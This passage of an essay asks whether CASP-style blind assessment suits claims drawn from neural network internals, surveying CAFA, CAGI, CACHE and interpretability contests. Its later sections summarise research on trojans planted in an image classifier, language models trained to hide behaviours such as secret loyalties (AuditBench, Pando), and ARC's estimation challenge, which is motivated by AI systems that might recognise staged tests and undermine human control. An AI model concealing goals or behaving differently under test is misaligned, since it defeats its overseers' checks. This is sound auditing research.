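*Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* reports that no prediction of a previously unseen natural RNA structure had a TM-score above 0.8. The TM-score measures how well two structures agree overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper places RNA structure prediction in a "pre-AlphaFold era". Predictors got most of the standard base pairs right, which hold a double helix together, but they were much worse at the unusual pairs, which often hold the rest of the molecule in shape. Experimenters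 had found six unusual pairs in one RNA target, R1205. The closest model contained none of them and included one that does not exist.

The laboratories that had measured the structures reached the same general verdict, writing in *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers* that predictions for nucleic acids lag far behind those for proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the public archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures for networks to learn from.

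CASP's record has also corrected pessimism. Over recent rounds, scores for membrane proteins, which sit in the walls of cells, were indistinguishable from those for other proteins, although people had suggested that predictors do worse on them. The last three rounds included only 15 evaluation units from membrane proteins, and the organisers still asked for more in CASP17. The size of the target mattered more. Of the 21 evaluation units where no model reached a GDT_TS of 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

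CASP17 gave immune complexes their own category. Mao and Yang reported on 30 November 2026 that the Nankai and Tianjin team had succeeded with complexes. The team also came first for immune complexes and for single proteins. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and then selects from their models. The supercomputing centre's announcement lists rankings but not scores, so it doesn't show whether anyone has overcome the difficulties of 2024.

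### Predictions other than shapes

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the format suits anything but structures. Yet CASP has already stretched it some way. In CASP16, drug companies supplied data on small molecules that bind to proteins, and for some of them predictors had to estimate how tightly each molecule binds. The answer to that question is a number, and what chemists mostly want to know is the order from weakest to strongest. Assessors compared the predicted and measured orders with Kendall's τ. For a list without ties it is

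τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The result was only 0.42, which would mean that about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the predictions very unsuccessful. The organisers then gave predictors the measured structures of the complexes, but their second attempts were no better, so wrong structures were probably not the main problem. We can learn something from a test of this kind about where an explanation fails, without looking inside the methods.

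CASP16 also asked predictors where water and ions gather around a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. Two experimental teams had measured this independently, so the assessors could use the agreement between the two experiments as a ceiling for the predictions, which fell well below it. In another trial, predictors described the range of positions taken by a flexible link between two parts of a protein. Assessors compared each of the 35 entries with two kinds of measurement. None came close to matching both, and the entries that fitted one kind best did not rank highly on the other.

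These trials were small, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues openly say they were hard to judge. But the trials show that the answer in a blind assessment can be an ordering or a distribution, not only a set of coordinates, provided someone has measured it and kept it private.

### The argument for blind assessment in AI-driven biology

In their summary of a workshop at the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026, Andreoletti and colleagues write that when evaluations can't be trusted, "entire research programs can chase mirages". They credit independent blind assessment with repeatedly speeding up progress across computational biology. Their examples include CASP and CAFA, a challenge in which groups predict what proteins do.

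Andreoletti and colleagues argue that strict separation of training and test data gives outsiders grounds for trust, that shared tasks and software make results easier to reproduce, and that repeated rounds show developers how methods fail and what to work on. They consider this more urgent for large neural networks because test data could leak into their training data, and they note that funders, journals and regulators increasingly look to community tests when setting standards of evidence. These networks also make the tests harder to run. They acknowledge that keeping data truly hidden conflicts with open science, and that the cost of computing keeps some groups out.

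The workshop summary gives limited evidence for the benefits it claims. It doesn't compare fields that adopted blind challenges with similar fields that did not, and structure prediction had other advantages, especially a large public archive of solved structures. The evidence that blind assessment separates good methods from bad ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that it speeds up scientific progress.

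Andreoletti and colleagues write about computational methods in general and do not discuss the internals of neural networks. Applying their argument to claims drawn from those internals is an inference, but there is good reason to make it. The people who make such claims are in much the same position as structure predictors before 1994. They generally choose their own tests and can often see the test data, and a reader of their paper may never learn how many other features they examined and dropped.

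CASP's rules address each of these problems. Under a blind assessment, the researcher who thinks that winding veins in the eye are an early sign of kidney disease would have to state her claim in a form that can fail: among patients of the same age, those whose veins wind more than a stated amount will develop kidney disease at least one and a half times as often as the others. The organisers would hold records from a hospital she has never worked with. She could send them a program that measures the veins, as in the "model-to-data" arrangement, so no patient records would have to leave the hospital. An assessor would then run the program and count the cases.

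The organisers would also publish the failures. CASP posts every group's results on its website, so readers can see how many attempts were made for each success. A journal article about one striking feature rarely gives that number. If a team had to register all twenty of its claims and nineteen failed, readers would have less confidence in the twentieth.

### A single hypothesis and a method's record

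CASP can rank methods because each method produces models for dozens of targets. Extending the format to hypotheses is difficult because a hypothesis is a single statement that turns out true or false, and one result can't support a ranking.

Defenders of the format can reply that a way of reading internals is itself a method. Suppose a team always follows the same procedure. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a medical network, takes the feature with the largest attribution, has a language model label it, and turns the label into a claim about patients. The team applies this procedure to 40 networks, each trained on a different disease. For comparison, a panel of doctors who have not seen the networks proposes one new sign for each of the same diseases. Sealed patient data then give these results, which are invented:

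| | Doctors right | Doctors wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team right | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Team wrong | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The 24 diseases on which both were right or both were wrong can't separate them. On the other 16, the team won 12 times and the doctors 4 times. If the two approaches were equally good, each of these 16 results would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of 12 or more wins for the team would be

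(1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.038

or about 4%. That is fair evidence for the procedure, though not overwhelming. From a single disease, nobody could have learned much about it either way.

If the team applies its procedure to a forty-first disease of the same general kind, a doctor judging the new hypothesis can start from the record's success rate of about 65%. With 40 trials the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or 7.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 80%. That range is wide, but it is based on test results rather than on how convincing the new claim sounds.

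Biologists already reason this way about AlphaFold. Someone who uses it on a protein that nobody has measured can't check the predicted structure. She trusts it because AlphaFold did well on other proteins whose structures it had not seen, and because its accuracy estimates help her tell which parts of the prediction are more reliable. A team that reads scientific claims out of a neural network could likewise attach a probability to each claim, and assessors could check whether the claims rated at 80% were true about 80% of the time.

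The procedure doesn't have to be automatic. CASP ranks human groups as well as servers. If a researcher picks features by experience and keeps changing her tools, her record still counts, but only for her, and other people can't claim it by running the same software. For much of CASP's history, human groups did better than servers. In CASP16, however, the best group on single proteins was a server, which might encourage the organizers of such a contest to ask for fixed procedures from the start.

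However, a procedure's record is a guide only to cases like those in it. Structure prediction methods that excelled on proteins, for example, did poorly on RNA. Similarly, a procedure that finds real signs of disease in photographs of the eye might find nothing useful in a network trained on protein sequences. A procedure must also yield dozens of testable claims before its record means much, and a research team may spend a year on one claim. Finally, a good record can't settle whether a particular claim is true. In the invented example, 14 of the team's 40 claims were false, so a hospital that wanted to screen patients by their veins would still need the data on veins.

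## The case that the format does not transfer directly

The invented contest over 40 diseases assumed that someone held sealed patient data for every claim the team or the doctors might make. A sceptic can answer that the difficulty is in getting such data. CASP gets free answers from laboratories because of fortunate facts about protein structures, and copying CASP's rules cannot reproduce those facts.

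*Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment*, a paper on a blind exercise for protein function, attributes CASP's success partly to demanding true predictions, choosing representative measures and treating distinct sub-problems as separate tasks. Any organiser can adopt these rules, but the sceptic's case rests on four conditions that depend on the subject being studied.

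### What CASP can take for granted

Every group in CASP receives the same sequence, so a higher score on that target means a better prediction. But if two teams study the same network trained on eye photographs, one might propose that winding veins are a sign of kidney disease and the other that pale spots are a sign of stroke. If only the claim about veins holds up, the first team may be better at reading networks, or it may have picked an easier claim.

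In CASP, the answer will also exist anyway, because laboratories solve protein structures for their own reasons and with their own money. For a claim about the veins of kidney patients, perhaps nobody is taking the measurements that would test it.

CASP scores predictions against solved structures, which give a position for almost every atom the experimenters could see, so a misplaced atom shows up as an error. In most sciences, however, a gap in the record usually means that nobody has looked.

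Finally, CASP assessors can measure how close a prediction is to the answer. A predicted structure with a GDT_TS of 60 is closer to the real one than a prediction with a score of 40. But if the claim is that winding veins predict kidney disease, and they turn out to predict heart disease instead, or kidney disease only in smokers, then the claim was partly right and no formula can measure how much.

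The sceptic's best argument is that a contest judged only by experiments that laboratories were doing anyway would leave out much of what it was meant to judge. A laboratory usually starts a measurement because someone there already thinks the question worth asking, so people probably thought of the question without the network's help. Researchers who study a network's internals hope above all for ideas that nobody has had, and nobody is running experiments to test those.

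Three blind exercises in biology already run without one or more of these conditions. One waits for answers to accumulate, one uses unpublished data from a different laboratory for each challenge, and one funds its own experiments.

### Waiting for answers to accumulate

CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, tests predictions of what proteins do. Biologists record a protein's functions as terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary whose three branches cover what the protein does at the molecular level, which larger process it contributes to, and where in the cell it works. Attaching a term to a protein is called annotation.

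The organisers have started a new round about every three years since 2010. They release the sequences of proteins whose functions are unknown or only partly known. *ProLanGO*, a paper by entrants in the third round, reports that groups usually have about four months to submit predictions, and that the organisers then wait, usually for six to twelve months, while laboratories publish more experiments. The organisers then score each group on the proteins that have gained experimental annotations since the deadline. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement* calls this a "time-delayed evaluation".

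The delay makes the test very hard to cheat, because at the deadline not even the organisers know which proteins will gain annotations, and many of the experiments are unfinished or not yet begun. But it also means the organisers can't choose the targets they score. They have to release many more proteins than they will be able to use, and the work of other laboratories determines which ones can be scored.

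Groups attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to every term they predict. To score them, the organisers choose a cut-off t and keep only the terms with a confidence of at least t. Precision is the share of the kept terms that experiments have confirmed, and recall is the share of the confirmed terms that the group kept. The score is

F-max = the highest value, over all cut-offs t, of 2 × pr(t) × rc(t) / (pr(t) + rc(t))

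Here pr(t) is the precision averaged over the proteins for which the group still has a prediction at that cut-off, and rc(t) is the recall averaged over all the scored proteins. The formula combines the two in the same way as CASP's interface contact score. Each group is scored at its best cut-off, so a group that rarely states a confidence above 0.5 isn't penalised for its caution.

*The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* ranks the methods from three rounds by F-max, alongside two baselines. The naïve baseline gives every protein the same terms, based on how common each term is. The other copies terms from proteins with similar sequences, which it finds using BLAST, a standard search program.

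A simplified, invented example shows how a correct prediction can count as false. A round contains only one protein, which has three functions: it binds ATP (the cell's fuel molecule), has kinase activity (it attaches phosphate groups to other molecules) and binds RNA. When the organisers score the round, laboratories have confirmed ATP binding and kinase activity, but nobody has tested for RNA binding. Group A predicted RNA binding with a confidence of 0.9, ATP binding with 0.8, kinase activity with 0.7 and, wrongly, DNA binding with 0.3.

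| Cut-off | Terms kept | Precision | Recall | F | F after RNA binding is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | RNA binding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | the above and ATP binding | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | the above and kinase activity | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | the above and DNA binding | 2/4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Group A's F-max is 0.80. Group B predicted only ATP binding and kinase activity, so it gets a perfect 1. Two years later a laboratory shows that the protein does bind RNA. With RNA binding added to the record, Group A would score 1 and Group B 0.80. Group A lost the round because it correctly predicted a function that Group B missed.

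How much this matters in practice depends on how many annotations are missing and which ones. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from the fourth round, which involved 148 methods from 70 research groups and 46,205 proteins. The organisers let annotations accumulate for five years, longer than in any earlier round, and the ranking of the methods in the traditional tests stayed stable over that time. If missing annotations had been distorting the ranking, it should have shifted as laboratories filled the gaps.

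A stable ranking can still be biased. If laboratories keep studying the same popular functions, a method that favours those functions will do well year after year. The fourth round also introduced a "partial knowledge" test on proteins that already had experimental annotations in one branch of the vocabulary and then gained more in the same branch. Methods did worse on this test, and their ranking was less stable. This weakens the reassurance from CAFA, because the test is its closest to a scientific claim read out of a network, which will often add to a subject that people have already studied.

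Organisers can shrink the gaps. A conference abstract published by the International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB) proposes a benchmark that also uses negative annotations, which record that a protein lacks a function. CAFA's third round went further and added new experiments. According to *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*, these produced new annotations for hundreds of genes. Experimenters screened genes of the fungus *Candida albicans* for a role in forming biofilms (layers of cells that cling to a surface) and tested fruit-fly genes for a role in long-term memory. When a screen covers every gene, a prediction that a gene has a role can fairly count as wrong if the screen finds none. The best methods clearly beat the baselines in both species but left much room for improvement.

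### Borrowing one laboratory's data

The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) is a direct attempt to apply CASP's format to another subject, the effects of differences in DNA on molecules, cells and people. Laboratories and hospitals supply unpublished measurements, and entrants predict them from the genetic data. Jain, Bakolitsa and colleagues (2024) write in *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* that CAGI's organisers modelled its protocols on CASP's. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, is a co-author.

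Before CAGI, many separate studies had compared methods for predicting the impact of genetic variants. According to *Genome interpretation using in silico predictors of variant impact*, each study covered only a few methods and did not account for the possibility that a method had been trained on the test variants. Testing on unpublished data largely prevents that overlap. But the organisers have to take whatever data laboratories offer, so the questions change with the data.

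The first five rounds spanned a decade and drew 738 submissions to 50 challenges. In one challenge, entrants estimated how much activity 163 variants of the enzyme NAGLU retain. In another, they estimated how much of the protein PTEN a cell contains, for each of 3,716 variants. In others, they predicted which of 111 people had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, or how single changes in DNA affect splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the RNA copy of a gene.

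The retrospective's clearest results concern missense variants, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another. Jain and colleagues reanalysed ten challenges in which laboratories had measured the biochemical effects of such variants. A leading method's predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measurements, against 0.36 for PolyPhen-2, an older program used as the baseline. Predictions of exact effect sizes were much worse. The strictest measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a method that always gives the average measured value. The best R² averaged −0.19 over the ten challenges.

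The two results are compatible because, as with CASP's accuracy estimates, a method whose predictions are all too high by a constant amount still gets a perfect correlation. Suppose three variants have measured activities of 10, 20 and 30, and a method predicts 60, 70 and 80. Each prediction is 50 too high, so R² is 1 − 7500/200, or −36.5. Assessors could rank such a method first or last, depending on whether they want to know which variants are worse or how bad each one is.

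In the NAGLU results, a leading method's predictions of severe damage were informative for doctors, but its reassuring predictions were not. People whose variants leave less than 15% of the enzyme's normal activity tend to develop Sanfilippo B disease. The method placed 15 variants below that level, and laboratory measurements confirmed 12 of them. But it missed 28 of the 40 variants that the laboratory had measured below 15%.

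About a quarter of the rare variants in this gene are harmful, so the odds of harm before any prediction are 1 to 3. The strongest predictions of harm multiply those odds by about 15, giving 5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.8. Clinical guidelines require 0.90 before a doctor calls a variant "likely pathogenic", so computation alone could not settle these cases. But Jain and colleagues conclude that such methods are generally more reliable than the guidelines imply, though they found the evidence on splicing, gene regulation and common diseases less definitive.

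These findings are useful, but it is difficult to build a history of progress from them. Across the ten challenges, the correlation for the leading methods ran from 0.24 to 0.84. A low correlation might mean that the methods were bad, the protein was hard to predict or the measurements were noisy. The organisers can run PolyPhen-2, an older program, on every data set to see how much newer methods have improved on it. But in the retrospective, the effect of better methods can't be separated from that of larger and more reliable training data. Easy and hard rounds are difficult to compare in CASP too, but CASP nearly always measures the same kind of thing. Jain and colleagues call the diversity and quality of data the "biggest obstacle" to clear assessment and name it as a key difference from CASP.

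When an assessment relies on one laboratory, that laboratory's mistakes also affect the assessment. The assessor of the NAGLU challenge found ten variants for which the experimental results strongly contradicted every method's prediction. Without them, the correlation between the leading methods' predictions and the measurements rises from 0.6 to 0.73. Either the methods share a weakness or the experiment went wrong, and finding out which would require new experiments. In a splicing challenge, two assays of the same variants gave conflicting results for a number of them.

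Patient data caused further problems. In early challenges on Crohn's disease and bipolar disorder, the samples contained batch effects, which are differences left by the way laboratories processed them. A method can use these differences to identify the patients without detecting anything about the disease, much as the hospital's network might react to the colour cast of a clinic's camera. In two other challenges, clinical information leaked. One entrant in a challenge to match genomes with personal profiles used the blog of the project that had collected the data.

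Some CAGI challenges included cases that nobody had solved. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto supplied the genomes of children whom its specialists had been unable to diagnose. In the first of two such challenges, the referring doctors accepted variants proposed by entrants as the diagnosis for two children. The doctors had no hidden answer to check against, so they relied partly on how well each variant explained the child's symptoms. The results were medically useful, but the test was weaker because plausibility was part of the standard. *Critical assessment of variant prioritization methods for rare disease diagnosis* describes a later challenge with a test set of 30 families, 14 solved and 16 unsolved. According to *An AI-based approach driven by genotypes and phenotypes*, the organisers scored entrants on the solved cases and included the unsolved ones to find new candidates.

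CAGI has also borrowed CAFA's method of waiting for answers to appear after predictions are made. In one challenge the organisers recorded predictions in May 2018 and tested them on variants that two databases classified between then and December 2020. The leading methods had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.92. AUC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The result is encouraging, but experts may use computational predictions when they classify variants, so some methods may have helped to produce the answers they were scored against.

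### Paying for the experiments

In CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, entrants look for small molecules that bind a chosen protein, an early step towards a drug. The organisers buy and test the proposed molecules, so they generate the data only after the predictions are in. Li, Ackloo and colleagues write in *CACHE Challenge #1* that earlier challenges of this kind had instead asked for predictions of existing data that the organisers kept hidden.

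The first challenge concerned one part of LRRK2, a protein involved in inherited Parkinson's disease. The protein's structure was public, but nobody had reported a molecule that binds to that part. CACHE's *Challenge #1* notes that the Michael J. Fox Foundation, which funds Parkinson's research, supported the work. Applicants rated one another's proposed methods without knowing whose they were. The organisers then invited the best 25 teams, a limit set by the cost of the experiments, and 23 finished.

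Each team had two months to choose up to 100 molecules, mostly from a catalogue of 36 billion that the supplier Enamine offered to make. The organisers obtained 1,955 molecules and tested them in two rounds with opposite aims.

The first round was lenient to avoid discarding a good method. A laboratory fixed the protein to a chip and measured whether each molecule stuck to it. After retesting 440 molecules at a series of concentrations, it sent 73, from 18 teams, to the second round. About half of the 73 had shown signs of dissolving poorly, and clumps of a molecule can look like real binding, but Li and colleagues kept them in. Keeping one of them proved useful, because a close relative of it later dissolved properly and bound clearly.

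In the second round, teams chose close relatives, called analogs, of their surviving molecules, and the laboratory tested 714 of them. A single molecule may seem to bind because of a contaminated batch or a quirk of the assay. These explanations become much less likely if several of its analogs also bind and a different kind of assay gives the same result. A committee of industry experts reviewed the evidence and found seven families of molecules convincing, each from a different team. The molecules bound weakly. They occupied half of the protein at concentrations between 18 and 140 micromolar, while many drugs do so at a thousandth of that or less.

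Later challenges had other targets and quite different rates of success. In *CACHE Challenge #3*, Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues (2026) report on a coronavirus protein, and CACHE has posted the results of the fourth challenge, on a target for cancer drugs. Conscience, a Canadian non-profit that helps to run the series, announced the results of the fifth in August 2026 in *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR*.

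| Challenge | Molecules tested in round 1 | Advanced to round 2 | Analogs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,955 | 73 | 714 | 7 families confirmed |
| 3 | 1,739 | 28 | 296 | 7 methods named as best |
| 4 | 1,688 | 10 | 201 | 2 molecules clearly confirmed |
| 5 | 1,455 | 44 | 576 | 9 teams successful |

CACHE is the closest precedent for claims that nobody was already testing. In the first challenge, teams proposed molecules that they predicted would bind a particular part of LRRK2, and the organisers tested whether they did. In nearly every case, no laboratory had planned to check the prediction. The researcher with the claim about winding veins likewise needs someone to test it.

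The organisers could test all 1,955 hypotheses with one main assay because they fixed the protein in advance. Someone who wanted to copy this format for claims read out of neural networks could choose one large archive of eye photographs linked to records of later kidney disease, and invite each team to propose up to 100 measurable signs of the disease. The first round would look for any association between each sign and the disease. The second would test variations on each surviving claim, such as another way of measuring how much a vein winds, or patients from another hospital. Testing would take more work if teams could make claims about whatever they liked.

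CACHE also had to decide how to treat findings that weren't very new. Its third challenge asked for molecules unlike those already published, yet 27 of the 28 that reached the second round contained a structure that imitates the same part of the protein's natural partner as earlier molecules did. Foldit, an online puzzle game whose players design molecules, entered a team. Staff member rmoretti wrote in *CACHE #3 and CASP Results Posted* that the team had the second-most hits in the first round but was not among those named as doing well, because all its hits resembled known ones. A contest for new scientific claims would need a similar rule, or teams could win by restating what is already known.

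Even commissioned experiments leave some answers uncertain. In the third challenge, experimenters also soaked every molecule into crystals of the protein and found 44 of them bound to it. Half of these had shown no clear binding in the earlier tests, and three of that half counted as hits after a retest. In the first challenge, one of the confirming assays worked only on molecules that contain fluorine, so some real binders may have gone unconfirmed. Li and colleagues therefore treat a good result as evidence that a method works, but not a poor result as evidence that it fails. *Cache*, a paper by one of the teams in the first challenge, reports that the quality of the team's molecules "remains uncertain" after both rounds.

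Comparing teams is also difficult because each tests its own molecules, so a team may win by a lucky choice. CACHE planned to correct for this by giving every team the pooled list of molecules and asking which ones would bind. The organisers dropped this comparison in the first and fourth challenges because there were too few confirmed binders for it to mean much. They used it in the fifth, and the ranking changed. CACHE lists one team whose own molecules earned no points but whose choices from the pooled list earned 48.4, more than several successful teams. Another team had a good molecule of its own but scored zero on the pooled list.

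### Which conditions an assessment can do without

Defenders of CASP's format can point out that all these exercises continue despite their difficulties. CAGI held its seventh edition in December 2025. *Toward Advanced Quantitative Prediction of Missense Variant Effects* describes four CAGI challenges with about 8,900 to 19,100 variants each, far more than the 163 in the NAGLU challenge. CAFA and CACHE both published new results in 2026. On this view, a missing condition makes an assessment more expensive or less certain, but not impossible.

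The rankings also contain real information, though they are coarse. If every molecule in the first CACHE challenge had had the same chance of passing the first round, only about one of the 23 teams should have had no molecules pass, but five had none. Luck alone is a poor explanation for this, although the inference is weaker because some teams chose similar molecules, which tend to succeed or fail together. Small differences in score mean much less. CACHE gave the seven teams with confirmed families between 16 and 18 points, and the next team 15. CAGI's retrospective does not name winners and losers, because other measures might have picked out different methods.

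Broad conclusions hold up better than exact rankings. Two of the seven successful teams in the first CACHE challenge used only decades-old computational tools, and Li and colleagues conclude that newer neural networks had not brought a breakthrough. In CAFA's fourth round, several methods from the two previous rounds still ranked in the top ten in many tests.

| Condition | CAFA | CAGI | CACHE |
|---|---|---|---|
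| Everyone answers the same question | Yes | Within a challenge, but not from one challenge to the next | Same protein, but each team proposes its own molecules |
| The answer will exist anyway | For some proteins, which nobody can name in advance | Usually, if a laboratory will share it | No, the organisers pay for it |
| The answer is nearly complete | No | Usually for laboratory assays, not for undiagnosed patients | No, only for the molecules that teams propose |
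| Assessors can measure the distance from it | Yes | Usually, but on different scales | Partly, since a committee weighs the measurements |

CAFA shows that organisers don't need a complete answer if they score many proteins and accept that some correct predictions will count as false. CAGI shows that they don't need to ask the same kind of question in every round if they give up most comparisons between rounds. CACHE shows that nobody has to be working on the answer already, and that teams can compete with different hypotheses about the same target.

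The sceptic can accept all of this and still object that no exercise lacks all four conditions at once. CACHE pays for its answers and lets teams choose their hypotheses, but it tests them all for the same property. CAGI's questions vary widely, but within a challenge everyone predicts the same data. The hospital researcher could take part in a contest on one archive of photographs and one disease. If the organisers also admitted claims about protein folding or immune cells, they would need a separate experiment for each subject and would still have no measurement for ranking a claim about veins against a claim about proteins.

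## The case for other tests of network explanations

Even a contest that paid for the right experiment could leave the hospital researcher unable to explain the result. If patients with winding veins turn out to have healthy kidneys, either the network learned a false pattern or she misread the network. People who favour other tests would first check whether her description of the network is faithful, which they can do without patients because the question is about a computer program.

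Nobody knows the right description of most networks, which makes explanations of them hard to test. Researchers can get round this by planting a fact in a network and asking others to find it, or by asking for a prediction of the network's behaviour that a computer can check. Another proposal is for experts to keep re-examining findings after publication.

### Triggers planted in an image classifier

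Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest that ran from September 2023 to March 2024. The organisers planted trojans in a convolutional network, a common design for classifying images. A trojan is a fault that makes the network give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Such a network might label any photograph containing a fork as a goldfish but classify all other photographs normally. Ordinary test photographs rarely reveal the fault, but the organisers know exactly what triggers it.

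Some triggers were patches, which are small pictures pasted onto a photograph. Others were styles, which change the look of the whole image, or natural features, such as an object that appears in ordinary photographs.

The organisers disclosed 12 of the trojans. For each one, entrants had to submit ten machine-made images that showed what the trigger was, along with the code that produced them. The organisers planned to show the images to 100 people and ask them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Casper and others had already tried nine existing methods, and even when people saw the images from all nine together, they chose correctly only 49% of the time. A winning entry had to reach at least 50%.

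The entries set a new record on this benchmark, but Casper and colleagues conclude that it remains challenging to help people diagnose trojans reliably. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than the hospital researcher's, who has no list of eight explanations known to include the right one. Entrants also knew the 12 triggers, so they could check whether their images resembled the answer. A smaller contest on the same network was properly blind. The organisers kept four more triggers secret, let people use any method, and allowed one guess per trigger.

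### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers have since planted answers in language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a quirk and hide it, then measure how much a tool helps an investigator uncover it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly.

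In *AuditBench*, an AI agent investigated models and could use white-box tools, which examine a model's internals, or black-box tools, which only send inputs and read outputs. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box ones. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a better result for reading internals. Its method trains a language model to answer questions about another model's internal values. On models trained to keep secrets, this method beat the other white-box tools on all three tasks and matched or beat the best black-box tools on two.

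These comparisons matter because an investigator who can get the secret by asking enough questions doesn't need to read the internals. *Pando* (2026) criticises earlier tests for not limiting the number of questions, which makes it hard to isolate what the internals add. It plants a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks that leads to an answer, in a model and controls both the number of questions and whether the model has learned to explain itself. The test then credits a white-box tool only with what it adds to questioning.

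The same baseline would suit the hospital researcher. If she could have discovered that the network uses winding veins by editing photographs and watching the predicted risk change, her sparse autoencoder deserves little credit for the discovery.

However, planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones. Researchers usually add them in a short extra round of training on narrow material, and *Would this change your answer?* warns that results can depend heavily on how that training was done. In *AuditBench*, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how researchers planted the behaviour.

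### Recovering a rule from a network that learned it

In 2023, before the trojan contest, Casper set two puzzles in which the hidden answer was the rule that labelled the training data. People tried to work out the rule from a network trained on that data. These puzzles come closer to scientific discovery because the rule stands in for the world that scientists study.

The first network classified images of handwritten digits into two groups. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the rule measured each image's distance from one particular image by adding up the differences between their pixels. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got 0. A solution had to state this rule as pseudocode, an informal version of a computer program.

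Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule. Near the end of the network they identified "detectors" that responded to the chosen image and "anti-detectors" that responded to its opposite. The network gave a 1 when either kind responded and a 0 otherwise. Their most convincing evidence came from causal scrubbing, which swaps internal values that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Casper counts this as a clear success for the method, but he regrets having published the chosen image as a hint. Another person used the hint to find the rule by trying inputs, without examining the internals.

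In the second puzzle, a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sorted pairs of numbers into two groups. The sorting rule was deliberately awkward and used a running total, shown here for two pairs.

| Step | x = 4, y = 9 | x = 9, y = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0 and add 3 if x² < 200√y | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x | 1 | 1 |
| Round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, add the remainder and subtract 5 | −4 | −1 |
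| Add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and the total is below −3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Label: 0 if the total is negative, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network reached its labels but did not recover the rule. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network, which seemed to label each pair by its resemblance to nearby pairs. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" because he thought there was little room to improve on it, though a strict scorer comparing it with the rule would have failed it.

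Casper concludes that even an excellent understanding of how a network works may not yield useful knowledge of the subject it was trained on, because the network may never have found the rule. The puzzle supports him, but a single, very artificial rule can't show how often this happens with natural data.

Size is another obstacle. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a set of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. He and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but none larger. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. A network that reads medical scans is far larger, so the hospital researcher can realistically hope to explain only part of it.

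### Estimating a network's output from its weights

A planted answer takes work to prepare, and people may disagree about whether someone has found it. The White-Box Estimation Challenge avoids both problems by asking for numbers. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the long-term motive, which is to find out whether an AI system would undermine human control in an unusual situation. A highly intelligent system might recognise a staged test, so running the system on many inputs may not reveal whether it would.

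The contest starts with much simpler networks, whose weights are random. Each layer computes

h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the list of values from the previous layer, W⁽ˡ⁾ is a table of weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The input is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). An entrant's program receives the weights and must estimate the average value of every unit in the last layer over all possible inputs.

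In the first layer, an exact formula gives a unit's average output without running the network. If a unit adds two inputs with weights 3 and 4, the sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. In later layers the values are no longer normally distributed and depend on one another in complicated ways, so formulas need approximations, and the errors accumulate with depth.

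The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. This always works eventually, but each extra digit of accuracy takes about a hundred times as many samples. AIcrowd, the competition platform that runs the contest with the centre, uses a very large sample as the reference answer and scores each network by

score = MSE × max(0.5, C/B)

Here MSE is the average squared error, C is the computation used and B is the budget. Lower scores are better. A plain sampler that halves its number of samples doubles its squared error and halves C/B, so its score stays the same. Below half the budget, the second factor stops falling, so an inaccurate guess can't win just by using little computation. An entrant can beat plain sampling only by getting more accuracy from each unit of computation, and may use any method that does so, including cleverer sampling.

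| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
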